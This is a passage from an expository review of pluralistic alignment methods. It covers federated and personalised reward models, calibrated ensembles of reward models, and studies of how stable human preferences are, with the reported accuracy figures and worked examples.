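The researchers checked this by measuring margins, the score of the answer a person chose minus the score of the other answer. A margin is negative when the model predicts the choice wrongly. The FedAvg model's average margin was +2.38 when it was right and −2.34 when it was wrong. The group models' averages were much further from zero, at +22.88 and −12.39. Ten local steps corrected 92% of the FedAvg model's mistakes but only 26% of the group models'.

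Large wrong margins are hard to correct because the gradient of the training loss does not grow in proportion to the error. For a margin m, the size of the gradient with respect to m is σ(−m), which is 0.91 at m = −2.34 and never exceeds 1. A margin ten times further wrong therefore gets almost no extra correction from each training step.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes in direction and size after one local step. Their measure, the gradient quotient, is zero if the gradient stays the same. It was 0.10 for the FedAvg model, 0.86 for the group models and 1.14 for the single centralised model. Successive steps from the FedAvg model therefore tend to add up, while steps from the other models partly undo one another.

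The FedAvg model's lead over centralised training grew as devices took more local steps between averages, and it largely disappeared when the researchers made each step ten times smaller. The simulated task suits the explanation unusually well because everyone cares about the same two scales and differs only in which end they like. Adaptation just has to reverse a direction that the model already represents. If someone cares about a quality that few others notice, the shared model may never have learned to recognise it.

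### When one side is larger

In another simulation, the two groups that liked elementary answers had 15 members each and the two that liked PhD-level answers had five each. After 200 rounds, the FedAvg model's average accuracy was 61.80%, and after ten local steps it was 61.75%. Before those steps, accuracy was about 98% for the group that liked elementary, humorous answers and near 10% for the group that liked PhD-level, sober ones. The model's average margin on wrong predictions was −27.02. A local step moved 97% of the wrong predictions in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2%.

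A larger group was also affected. The group that liked elementary, sober answers had 15 members too, yet its accuracy rose slowly and was still behind after 80 steps. Half of the 40 people preferred sober answers, but the model had apparently drifted towards humour anyway, possibly because of who happened to take part in each round.

Chance plays a large part when only five of 40 people take part. The probability that a round includes nobody from a given group of five is

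C(35, 5) / C(40, 5) = 324,632 / 658,008 ≈ 49%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For a group of 15, it is 8%. A round includes nobody who likes PhD-level answers 22% of the time, compared with 2% when the two sides are equal, and in those rounds nothing offsets the majority's influence. Drawing five of the 100 people in the running example would leave out the 20 in 32% of rounds.

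Kim and colleagues then changed only the sampling. Each round included one person from each group plus one drawn from everyone, which raised the average share of those sampled who liked PhD-level answers from 25% to about 45%. The new model started at 54.95% and reached 92.35% after ten steps, with every group above 90%. This supports Gârbacea's claim that people with minority tastes can gain without anyone else being served badly, at least in a simulation. The burden falls mainly on the minority's devices, because a member of a group of five takes part about two and a half times as often as a member of a group of 15, and so does more computing and sends more updates to the server.

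The dissertation seems to contradict this finding. Kim also made the groups unequal and trained for 200 rounds, but the single FedAvg model remained the best starting point. This may be because of which groups were small. The dissertation gave five members each to the elementary, humorous group and the PhD-level, sober group, and 15 to each of the others. That left 20 people at each end of both scales, so opposite tastes could still cancel out. In the later study, 30 people preferred elementary answers and only ten preferred PhD-level ones.

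If this explanation is right, how evenly people are split on each taste matters more than the size of each group. A small group with an unusual combination of common tastes could do well under plain FedAvg. The 20 people who like caveats might not, because they are outnumbered four to one on that preference.

### How FedGD finds the groups

Balanced sampling requires the server to have a record of who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), finds latent groups during the first half of training and uses them in the second half.

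In the first phase, the server keeps several models, called experts, and assigns people to them at random. Every 20 rounds, it moves each person to the expert with the lowest loss on that person's held-back comparisons, as in FedBiscuit but without the forced balancing. The server then resets the experts to a common reference model, so that they don't keep what they learned from people who have moved to another expert.

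In the second phase, the server fixes the groups, discards the experts and trains one new model from scratch. It samples people evenly across the groups. It first averages their updates within each group, giving more weight to people with more data, and then averages the results across the groups that took part in the round, giving each group equal weight. Everyone receives the same finished model and adapts it locally.

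So FedGD uses clustering to decide who takes part in training, not which model each person gets. It recovered all four simulated groups exactly when given four experts, and accuracy changed little with two or three. With equal groups, starting afresh in the second phase gave 94.55% accuracy after ten steps, compared with 87.95% when training continued from the reference model. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to unreliable groupings in the early rounds.

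### Longer training and real annotators

In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues ran every federated method for 400 rounds in total. The table shows accuracy before and after adaptation, which used ten local steps in the simulations and 240 for the real annotators.

| Method | Equal groups | Unequal groups | Real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training only | 49.20% → 49.95% | 50.25% → 51.30% | 51.24% → 54.59% |
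| One centralised model | 51.80% → 53.70% | 56.00% → 56.90% | 58.06% → 61.00% |
| A centralised model for each true group | 92.10% → 92.15% | 92.30% → 91.70% | true groups unknown |
| FedBiscuit | 68.80% → 66.90% | 78.45% → 77.85% | 59.12% → 57.06% |
| FedAvg | 50.35% → 92.45% | 55.60% → 90.55% | 60.82% → 63.00% |
| FedGD | 49.15% → 94.55% | 54.95% → 92.35% | 60.59% → 64.41% |

Doubling the number of rounds from 200 to 400 removed most of plain FedAvg's problem with unequal groups. Its accuracy after ten steps rose from 61.75% to 90.55%, only 1.8 points behind FedGD. After 80 steps, both methods reached about 93.8%. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows learning without preventing it, and that FedGD's benefit is faster adaptation. Speed matters on a phone, but this advantage is much smaller than the 200-round results suggest.

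The 34 annotators of Reddit summaries had 50 test comparisons each. FedGD's accuracy was 64.41% and FedAvg's was 63.00%, a difference of about 24 correct answers out of 1,700 in a single training run. Accuracy varied between annotators, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points for FedGD and 9.1 for FedAvg. With 50 comparisons each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of almost seven points even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. These results are not enough to show that FedGD is better for real people, or that it helps those with unusual tastes.

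FedGD also scored higher with larger base models, by 1.8 points with Qwen-1.5B and 0.9 points with Gemma-2B. Replacing the original half-billion-parameter model with Gemma-2B raised both methods' accuracy by about eight points. A developer with real users would probably gain more from a better base model than from balanced sampling.

Kim and colleagues changed FedBiscuit to let each person keep and adapt their cluster's model, instead of training one language model by vote. It still did worse than FedGD in all three tests, and adaptation even lowered its accuracy with the real annotators. In the simulations, it scored 11 points higher with unequal groups than with equal ones, which is puzzling because its equal-sized clusters should suit equal groups best.

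FedBiscuit may have performed worse because its update rule gave each cluster's model too little effective training. The server weights each device's update by that person's share of everyone's data and gives the remaining weight to the old model. With 40 people who have equal amounts of data, one update moves a cluster's model only 2.5% of the way towards the newly trained version, whereas FedAvg replaces the whole model with the average of five new versions in every round. The centralised models for the true groups reached 92%, so the comparison is better evidence against this version of FedBiscuit than against grouping people correctly.

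### People who give little feedback

The most serious objection to individual adaptation is that most users of a chat system won't supply enough comparisons. Ten local steps require little computing, but they can use a lot of data. Each simulated person had 1,200 comparisons available for training, and the real annotators had more than 4,000 on average.

Cai and colleagues tested a more realistic case with 1,287 participants in PRISM, who had about six conversations each. They used half of each person's data for training or adaptation and the other half for testing. A non-personalised reward model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly, compared with 64.3% for VPL and 61.5% for PAL. Their own method scored 64.9% when built on the same underlying reward model and 65.3% with a newer one. With the underlying model held constant, personalisation therefore added about half a point. On Reddit summaries,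 where each person supplied 50 to 150 comparisons, it added 1.2 points.

Even with this method, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM participants was only about 38%, which is worse than guessing. This may largely reflect small test sets. If the method's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still score about 37% by chance. With so little data per person, researchers can hardly tell whether a low score reflects unusual preferences or chance.

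An option that takes fewer resources is to put someone's past comparisons in the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Gârbacea considers this attractive where storing parameters for each user isn't feasible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it with reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, so that the examples described someone with opposite tastes. After the swap, 85.95% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Some should stay the same, because most people reject a garbled answer whatever their tastes, but so little change suggests the models mostly ignored which answers the person had chosen.

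The models hadn't ignored the examples altogether. In one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a person had asked before. Their alternative writes each comparison into a small part of the model's parameters, W:

new W = old W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the change. Swapping the labels reverses the change, so it always depends on which answer was chosen. The formula avoids the usual resource-intensive training on each user's data, and the method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives. It still needs some comparisons from the person, and Wang and colleagues warn that fitting parameters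 to only a few comparisons can lead to overfitting.

Asking better questions can also reduce the amount of feedback needed. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user the most informative questions and predicts the remaining preferences. Its predictions matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed far fewer interactions. But this method carries the most risk for people with unusual combinations of preferences, because it fills in the gaps from what is common among others.

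*P-GenRM* (2026) also draws on other people by combining an individual's signals with those of a prototype. In tests with little data per user, its eight-billion-parameter model ranked answers slightly better than a general model almost 30 times larger (average rank correlation of 0.638 versus 0.619). These methods make individual adaptation more practical, but they reintroduce groups, because the system has to guess which other people someone resembles when that person has given little feedback.

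### People who never adapt the model

Some people will give no feedback and will have to use the starting model as it is. After 200 rounds, plain FedAvg's starting model would be wrong almost every time about the tastes of a user in the worst-served small group. That user might well stop using the system before supplying enough comparisons to correct it.

Balanced sampling reduces this bias but doesn't produce a good default. FedGD's starting model was barely better than chance because it was designed not to fit any particular person's preferences. A developer could keep a separate default for people who have given no feedback, but would then have to choose between pooling, maximin training and some other rule for training it.

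An accurate personal reward model also doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. Kim and colleagues tested only whether their models predicted people's choices. To use such a model with little computation, a developer could have one shared language model write ten answers and show each person the one that their own reward model scores highest. This fails if the shared model almost never writes the answers that a minority wants. The pooled policy in the earlier example gives y about once in 35,000 answers, so a batch of ten would contain y only about 0.03% of the time, however accurately the personal reward model scored it.

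## Several reward models that preserve the disagreement

Group models and personal models both require a developer to find out what a particular person likes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids this by training a small ensemble of reward models whose disagreements match the population's. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model and later decides how to use the language models.

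Opinion is often split, at least in surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers from each country. In 56.8% of the question–country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. This is partly because many questions offer more than two options, but a system that always gave the most popular answer would still leave out at least 40% of respondents in each of these cases.

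### What pairwise calibration requires

Let p* be the share of people who prefer answer x to answer y. Each reward model in the ensemble has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The ensemble's own share, p̂, is the total weight of the reward models that score x above y. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε,

where the average covers many questions and many pairs of answers.

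In the simplest version of the running example, 80 people always prefer x and 20 always prefer y. Five equally weighted reward models match this population if four score x higher and one scores y higher. If all five score x higher, the squared error is 0.04. Given a four-to-one split, FedBiscuit's majority vote would choose x every time, whereas this approach keeps the split until the developer decides what to do with it.

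Only the order of each reward model's scores matters. Comparing scores across models, a serious problem for maximin training, is therefore unnecessary. But this also means the ensemble doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

The method needs no group labels because it trains only on questions, pairs of answers and the share of people who preferred each answer. In principle, one judgment per pair is enough. Small panels make the observed shares noisy, but on average this noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's error, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best.

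But the method can't distinguish persistent disagreement from carelessness without a record of who judged what. If everyone in the example picks their less preferred answer 10% of the time, x wins 74% of comparisons. A perfectly calibrated ensemble then gives 26% of the weight to reward models that favour y, although only 20% of people prefer y.

### How few reward models are enough

The number of reward models needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. The proof uses k people chosen at random, each with a reward model that reproduces their preferences exactly. For a pair on which a share p of the population prefers x, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). At least one choice of k people must have an error no larger than the average, so 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up, are enough for a squared error of ε.

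This guarantee offers little protection to minorities. For five reward models, it caps the error at 0.05, but five models that all favour x have an error of 0.04. An ensemble can therefore satisfy the guarantee while ignoring the 20 completely. Smaller groups are even easier to miss. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else on one pair in ten, leaving them out adds only 0.00025 to the average error. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking for missing minority answers as well as measuring the overall fit.

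A second theorem concerns extreme views. An ensemble could match the population and still contain a reward model that most people would find objectionable. The paper gives each reward model a disagreement score, the probability that it contradicts a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen pair. It then proves that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the ensemble as a whole, up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1), without raising the calibration error above

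(√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

The developer chooses β, which must be at least 2, and higher values remove less.

In the running example, this procedure removes the only reward model that represents the 20. That model's disagreement score is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the other four. At β = 4, the procedure can remove up to a third of the weight, so it drops only this model, even though its score is slightly too low to make it an outlier under the paper's definition. The four remaining models all favour x, and the ensemble's error of 0.04 is well within the theorem's limit of 0.11. A developer who wants to exclude dangerous views would do better to judge each model by what it recommends than by how unpopular it is.

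### Training the ensemble

These theorems show that good ensembles exist, but finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, even for a single question with known shares. The paper uses a step-by-step shortcut instead:

1. Train one reward model on the observed shares, without first converting them to majority verdicts.
2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's share from the observed share.
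3. Train another reward model to fit what is left over.
4. Recalculate all the weights, and repeat from the second step.

In the example, the first reward model favours x, so the ensemble's share is 100% and the remainder is −20 points, which pushes the second model towards y. The best weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, so two unequally weighted reward models can match five equally weighted ones.

The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Three of the datasets contain human judgments, and the fourth contains judgments from other reward models. Ensembles of two to four models had lower calibration error on new prompts than a single reward model could achieve by always giving one answer or the other. The gains levelled off at around six models.

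That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a reward model restricted to all-or-nothing verdicts has an error of at least 0.04 on an 80–20 pair, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 80% has none. The ordinary model becomes a problem later, when training a language model with a weak drift penalty turns that 80% into nearly 100%. The case for an ensemble therefore depends on the language models trained from it, and the paper didn't train any. Instead, each reward model ranked 100 answers written by the same language model.

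The rankings differed, especially on MultiPref, the dataset where people disagreed most. But the sample answers in the paper are fairly similar, even though the researchers picked the prompts by hand. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that the first five reward models ranked highest were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in emphasis and length. For a question about which sport is hardest, two of the five ranked the same answer first. This is some evidence of variety, but it doesn't show that people with unusual tastes would be any happier.

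### Sampling, showing and choosing

The paper proposes three ways to use the finished language models, one for each form of pluralistic alignment. The system can pick one model at random for each answer, show answers from all of them, or let the user choose a model. The table assumes that each language model always gives the answer its reward model scores highest.

| Use | A member of the 20 receives | A member of the 80 receives |
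|---|---|---|
| Sampling one model per answer | y 20% of the time, x 80% | x 80% of the time, y 20% |
| Showing both answers | x and y every time | x and y every time |
| Letting the user choose | y every time | x every time |

Sampling gives everyone an unwanted answer some of the time. As in the earlier comparison with pooling, it also lowers the average match with what people want, here from 80% to 68%. Picking a model once for each person would be more consistent but no fairer, since about 16 of the 20 people who prefer y would always get x, and about 16 of the 80 who prefer x would always get y.

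Sampling makes more sense where repetition is a problem, as in brainstorming or story writing. It also lets people discover that an alternative exists. A member of the 20 has an 89% chance of seeing y at least once in ten answers.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a further argument for proportional rules in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. If each group's favourite answer appears in proportion to the group's share of the population, no group can get more than its share by misreporting its preferences. Outcomes under a proportional rule also change gradually. When support for x falls from 51% to 49%, majority rule switches every answer from x to y, while a proportional rule switches only two in 100.

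Showing both answers guarantees that the 20 see y, and the weights don't have to be accurate as long as at least one model produces y. Users have to read more, which is reasonable for advice on a contested question. But showing both answers works badly in this example, because the 80 want a direct answer and would also get one full of caveats. The system could merge the answers into a compromise, but then many people would lose their first choice.

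Choosing is the only use that gives everybody what they want, but it again requires information about the user. The paper suggests matching a stated preference to a description of each model, but reward models trained on anonymous shares have no descriptions. A developer could show users a few sample answers from each model and let them pick. Anyone who didn't pick would need a default, and the 20 would again depend on how the developer set it.

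### When people accept more than one answer

A comparison shows only which answer someone prefers. They might be content with the other, though y has so far counted as a loss for the 80 and x as a loss for the 20.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia directly whether AI answers to 107 prompts about local culture, language and policy were acceptable. Three participants judged all three answers to each prompt. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers, so a system that kept only the top answer would have discarded at least one that most judges accepted.

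The paper illustrates the idea with the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A person may prefer one date and still recognise the other as reasonable.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers accepted by a majority. So the study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the 79% figure isn't evidence that they agree on which ones. Only 21.5% of prompts had more than one answer that all three judges accepted.

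Even so, the difference between preference and acceptability matters a lot for minorities. Suppose that 70 of the 80 would accept y although they prefer x, while only five of the 20 would accept x. Giving everyone x leaves 15 people with an unacceptable answer, while giving everyone y leaves ten. The comparisons show the same 80–20 split however many people would accept the answer they don't prefer, so a developer who collects only comparisons can't tell that the loss to the 20 was avoidable. Sampling would also harm the majority much less, since its members would get an unacceptable answer only 2.5% of the time on average.

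Chua and colleagues didn't test whether the discarded answers were the favourites of any particular minority, so it is unclear how often this happens. Acceptability is also hard to compare between people. The strictest participant accepted an average of 1.33 answers per prompt and the most lenient 2.69, so "acceptable" probably meant different things to them.

### Matching shares without matching people

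An ensemble of reward models can match the share of people who prefer each answer in every pair and still contain no model that suits a real group. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers b, a, c and the other half ranks them c, a, b. Every pair splits 50–50. Two reward models that rank the answers a, b, c and c, b, a match those splits. But picking one of these models at random and giving its top answer would produce a half the time, although it is nobody's favourite, and would never produce b, which half the people like best.

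Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no method can reproduce the exact shares of first choices from comparisons alone. Their algorithm works out which shares are possible and gives each group's favourite at least a guaranteed fraction of its share. Sometimes the data allows only one set of shares, as in the earlier example with the compromise answer z. There, the majority's favourite, x, wins 80% of its comparisons against each rival, z wins only 20% against x, and y never beats z. A group can't be larger than its favourite's lowest win rate, so the shares must be 80% for x, 20% for z and zero for y.

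The same problem arises across questions. Suppose the same 20 people want caveats in both medical and legal answers. An ensemble of five could include one model that adds caveats only to medical answers and another that adds them only to legal ones. The ensemble would match the 80–20 split on both subjects, but any of the 20 who had to choose one model would get answers without caveats on at least one subject.

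Research on simulated surveys confirms that a simulated group can match a population overall without having realistic members. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) gave a language model many invented profiles and weighted its answers to match real survey results. This worked well on 14 rounds of an American survey, with an average squared error of 0.014 on new questions, even without demographic profiles of the real respondents. They also note that different ensembles of profiles can fit the same population, so a good fit doesn't show that any one simulated person represents an actual group.

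One remedy is to record which comparisons came from the same person. An anonymous number for each person would be enough, without recording age, religion or country. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tested a version of this by tying each member of an ensemble to one annotator. The method helped when annotators had labelled enough examples to show stable tendencies. It helped less in a dataset with 670 annotators, many of whom had supplied little data, and in another with only three annotators.

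### Questions that need one policy

Preserving disagreement can be harmful when the same rule should apply to everyone. If one model in five would help someone forge a prescription, a sampling system would have an 89% chance of providing that help at least once in ten attempts. Letting users choose would be worse, because a forger could select that model. Factual questions raise a similar problem, since a false belief held by a fifth of people shouldn't appear in a fifth of the answers.

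*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that its method may not suit highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. It also warns that refusing too readily makes a system less useful, and that apparently neutral wording can itself be biased. A developer could apply Gârbacea's limits on personalisation first and use the ensemble only for questions those limits leave open, though people also disagree about which moral and political questions need a common rule.

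## Whether preference groups exist and last

Every alternative to pooling depends on much of the disagreement between people lasting. If the 20 people who chose y today would mostly choose x tomorrow, a separate model for them would reflect chance variation in their choices. Maximin training would also serve the other 80 people less well to protect a group that no longer existed. Most preference datasets can't show whether disagreement lasts, because the same person rarely judges the same answers twice.

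### What anonymous choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out how much a developer can learn from forced choices without a record of who made them. They assume that each person has a stable tendency on each question. On a given occasion, the person may prefer x, prefer y or have no preference, and someone with no preference who still has to choose tosses a fair coin. Three quantities describe the question:

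- The direction, μ, is how often people prefer x minus how often they prefer y.
- The persistent disagreement, τ, measures how much people's tendencies differ. If x counts as 1, y as −1 and no preference as 0, each person has a long-run average, and τ is the variance of those averages. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if two equal camps always choose opposite answers.
- The no-preference share, α, is how often people have no preference.

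Anonymous choices reveal only the direction, because x wins with probability (1 + μ)/2 whatever the values of τ and α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these can take any values, from zero upwards, that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

When x wins 74% of comparisons, as in the running example, μ is 0.48 and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.77. The 74% could come from lasting groups, from identical people who choose inconsistently, or from 48 people in 100 who want x and 52 who don't care and choose at random. In the last case, y wins 26% of comparisons although nobody prefers it. Collecting choices from more people would measure the 74% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

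An even split is just as ambiguous. In every row of this table, x wins half the comparisons and two different people disagree half the time.

| What produces the 50–50 split | How often a person's answer changes on a repeat | How often people would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | never |
| Two equal camps with fixed preferences | 0% | never |
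| Nobody has a preference | 50% | always |

Separate models would help only the two camps. But a developer who has only anonymous forced choices can't tell which row applies, no matter how many choices they collect. This lack of information also limits attempts to maximise average satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that the population's average reward can't be learned from anonymous preferences.

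### Asking the same people twice

Repeated questions supply the missing information about persistence. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ/2.

Suppose two different people disagree about x and y 42% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. The gap is 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24, and the persistent disagreement is twice that, or 0.48. If people also disagreed with themselves 42% of the time, the persistent disagreement would be zero.

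This calculation measures the amount of lasting disagreement, but it can't determine the number of groups. The figures of 42% and 18% fit a population of 75 people who choose x nine times out of ten and 25 who choose y nine times out of ten. They also fit a population of 52 people who always choose x, 36 who choose x and y equally often, and 12 who always choose y. The minority that prefers y has 25 members in the first population and 12 in the second.

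If the 36 answer at random because they don't care, a "no preference" option would measure α directly. It can't replace repeat answers, because it doesn't distinguish fixed camps from people whose preferences vary at random. A developer needs both, though Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat answers for only a small part of the data. With repeat answers from 100 people, the estimate of 0.48 would typically be off by about 0.08, even if the overall split were known exactly.

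The formula assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their stable tendency. People who remember their earlier answer and repeat it out of habit will seem more consistent than they are, and the formula will count this as persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, which can't show how often this happens.

### Choosing among three answers

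Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for a way to detect different tastes when each person makes only one choice. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the weights vary between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights, choices between any two answers split 50–50, so comparing more pairs or recruiting more people would never reveal the two groups.

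Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal preference groups that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose answer x has no caveats, z has one and y has many. Half the people always prefer fewer caveats, and the other half always prefer more. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. But when people choose their favourite of the three, half pick x, half pick y and nobody picks z, whereas random choice would give each answer a third of the votes.

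Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that this works more generally. With enough people and sufficiently varied answers, having each person choose once among three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights.

The result depends on how people are assumed to be inconsistent. Suppose everyone were identical and wanted no caveats on some days and many caveats on others. They would also pick x half the time, y half the time and z never, so their choices would look like those of two separate groups. The theorem's assumptions exclude this population, but repeating the question with the same people would reveal that their answers change. Three-way choices are easy to add to a survey, but they are a poor substitute for asking the same people again. They also describe only the population, so a developer who knows that half the people want caveats still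 doesn't know whether a particular user does.

### Retests over days and weeks

The largest retest so far used a medical dilemma rather than chat answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design in two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants.

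On average, the 404 participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when it involved many trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of repeats. If opinion on such a case were evenly split, two people would disagree 50% of the time, and the persistent disagreement would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36. So even people who often change their answers can have lasting differences. These participants were probably more careful than most, because they were the 404 of 1,410 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

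Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate decision model to each person's answers in each session. Each person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.12. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions. Some participants also relied on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. A developer can't tell which from the choices alone.

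People seem to be less consistent about chat answers, though the evidence is limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal information, ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be chance. Participants could also call the answers about the same, so some of the changes were from a preference to a tie.

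If all 32% had been reversals, even a perfect model of these ten people's tastes could predict only about 80% of their choices. That limit matters when judging personal reward models, which were only about 65% accurate with real annotators in tests by Kim and Cai and their colleagues. Some of the models' errors must come from users who would contradict themselves. The retest can't show how much of the disagreement between people lasts, because each of the ten participants judged answers to their own questions.

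### Repeated judgments in PRISM

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, where people score answers on a 100-point scale, for cases in which one person happened to score two nearly identical exchanges. They found 683, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of them differing by less than 15.

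In 44 of the 136 cases, the question, answer and model were identical. One participant scored the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion but gave a score anyway. They attribute another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

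The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistent scores, so the cases don't show how often people are inconsistent, and the 57% classed as non-attitudes is not a share of all PRISM judgments. The classification also relies partly on the content, which helps explain why all the inconsistent scores for generic greetings counted as non-attitudes. Someone whose score for an answer falls from 87 to 54 might still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

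Removing annotators who rate inconsistently can also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent people gave lower harm ratings. Removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent people may not have had clearer opinions, because someone who rates almost everything near the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent.

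Age, politics and other personal traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. This suggests that no declared group's answers are much noisier than another's, which is mildly reassuring for comparing them.

Consistent answers can also suggest preference groups that don't exist. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently and keep disagreeing, but they might have the same preferences and only be interpreting the question differently. In that case, clearer instructions would be a better remedy than separate models.

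### Patterns that appear only over many answers

Individual tendencies can be stable and still hard to see in any one judgment. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which annotator had written an explanation, after removing as much of the sentences' content as they could. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single item, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging 50 items by the same annotator raised accuracy to 96.4%.

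This is good evidence that annotators aren't interchangeable, and it explains why having so little feedback per person is a problem for both clustering and personalisation. But the classifier could be relying on writing habits, such as length and frequent use of words like "might", that have little to do with which answers a person would like. Telling four people apart is also much easier than placing a new user among thousands. Chen and colleagues didn't bring the annotators back later, so the patterns are stable across items but may not be stable over time.

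### Change over months

Nobody seems to have published a study that retests preferences between chat answers over months, though developers use preference data for at least that long. The closest evidence comes from related fields and is mixed. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers. Ratings were more stable in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023), a survey about how people perceive chat and voice systems. Its scores for how human-like a system's communication seemed had correlations of 0.69 and 0.80 between sessions held weeks apart (12 at most). These scores combine several items, which makes them steadier than single choices, and they measure perceptions rather than preferences.

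Methods differ in how much they depend on stable preferences. An ensemble of reward models can remain accurate when individuals change their minds, provided that about as many switch in each direction. A personal model or a fixed cluster would become wrong for everyone who switched. The choice between these methods should therefore depend on whether individual preferences are stable, as well as whether the overall split is.

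### What a declared group predicts about a person

Declared groups such as men and women, or conservatives and liberals, often give different ratings on average, but a person's group may still be a weak predictor of what that person wants.

Suppose 55% of one declared group and 45% of another have a lasting preference for answer x, and each group has 5,000 people. Each person makes one choice, with a 90% chance of following their own preference. Answer x then wins 54% of the choices in the first group and 46% in the second. Chance would typically shift this gap by only about one point, so a gap of eight points would be overwhelming evidence that the groups differ. Yet predicting people's choices from their group alone would be right only 54% of the time.

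Knowing one earlier choice by the same person would raise the accuracy of predicting their choice to 82%. Knowing their group as well wouldn't improve it further, because in either group someone who chose y before is still likely to choose it again. Differences between the groups account for only 1% of the persistent disagreement, and differences among people within each group account for the rest.

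*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with real annotators, using 111,780 judgments by 5,002 people of whether online comments were toxic. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. The researchers began with a model that had a separate layer for each annotator, then added layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

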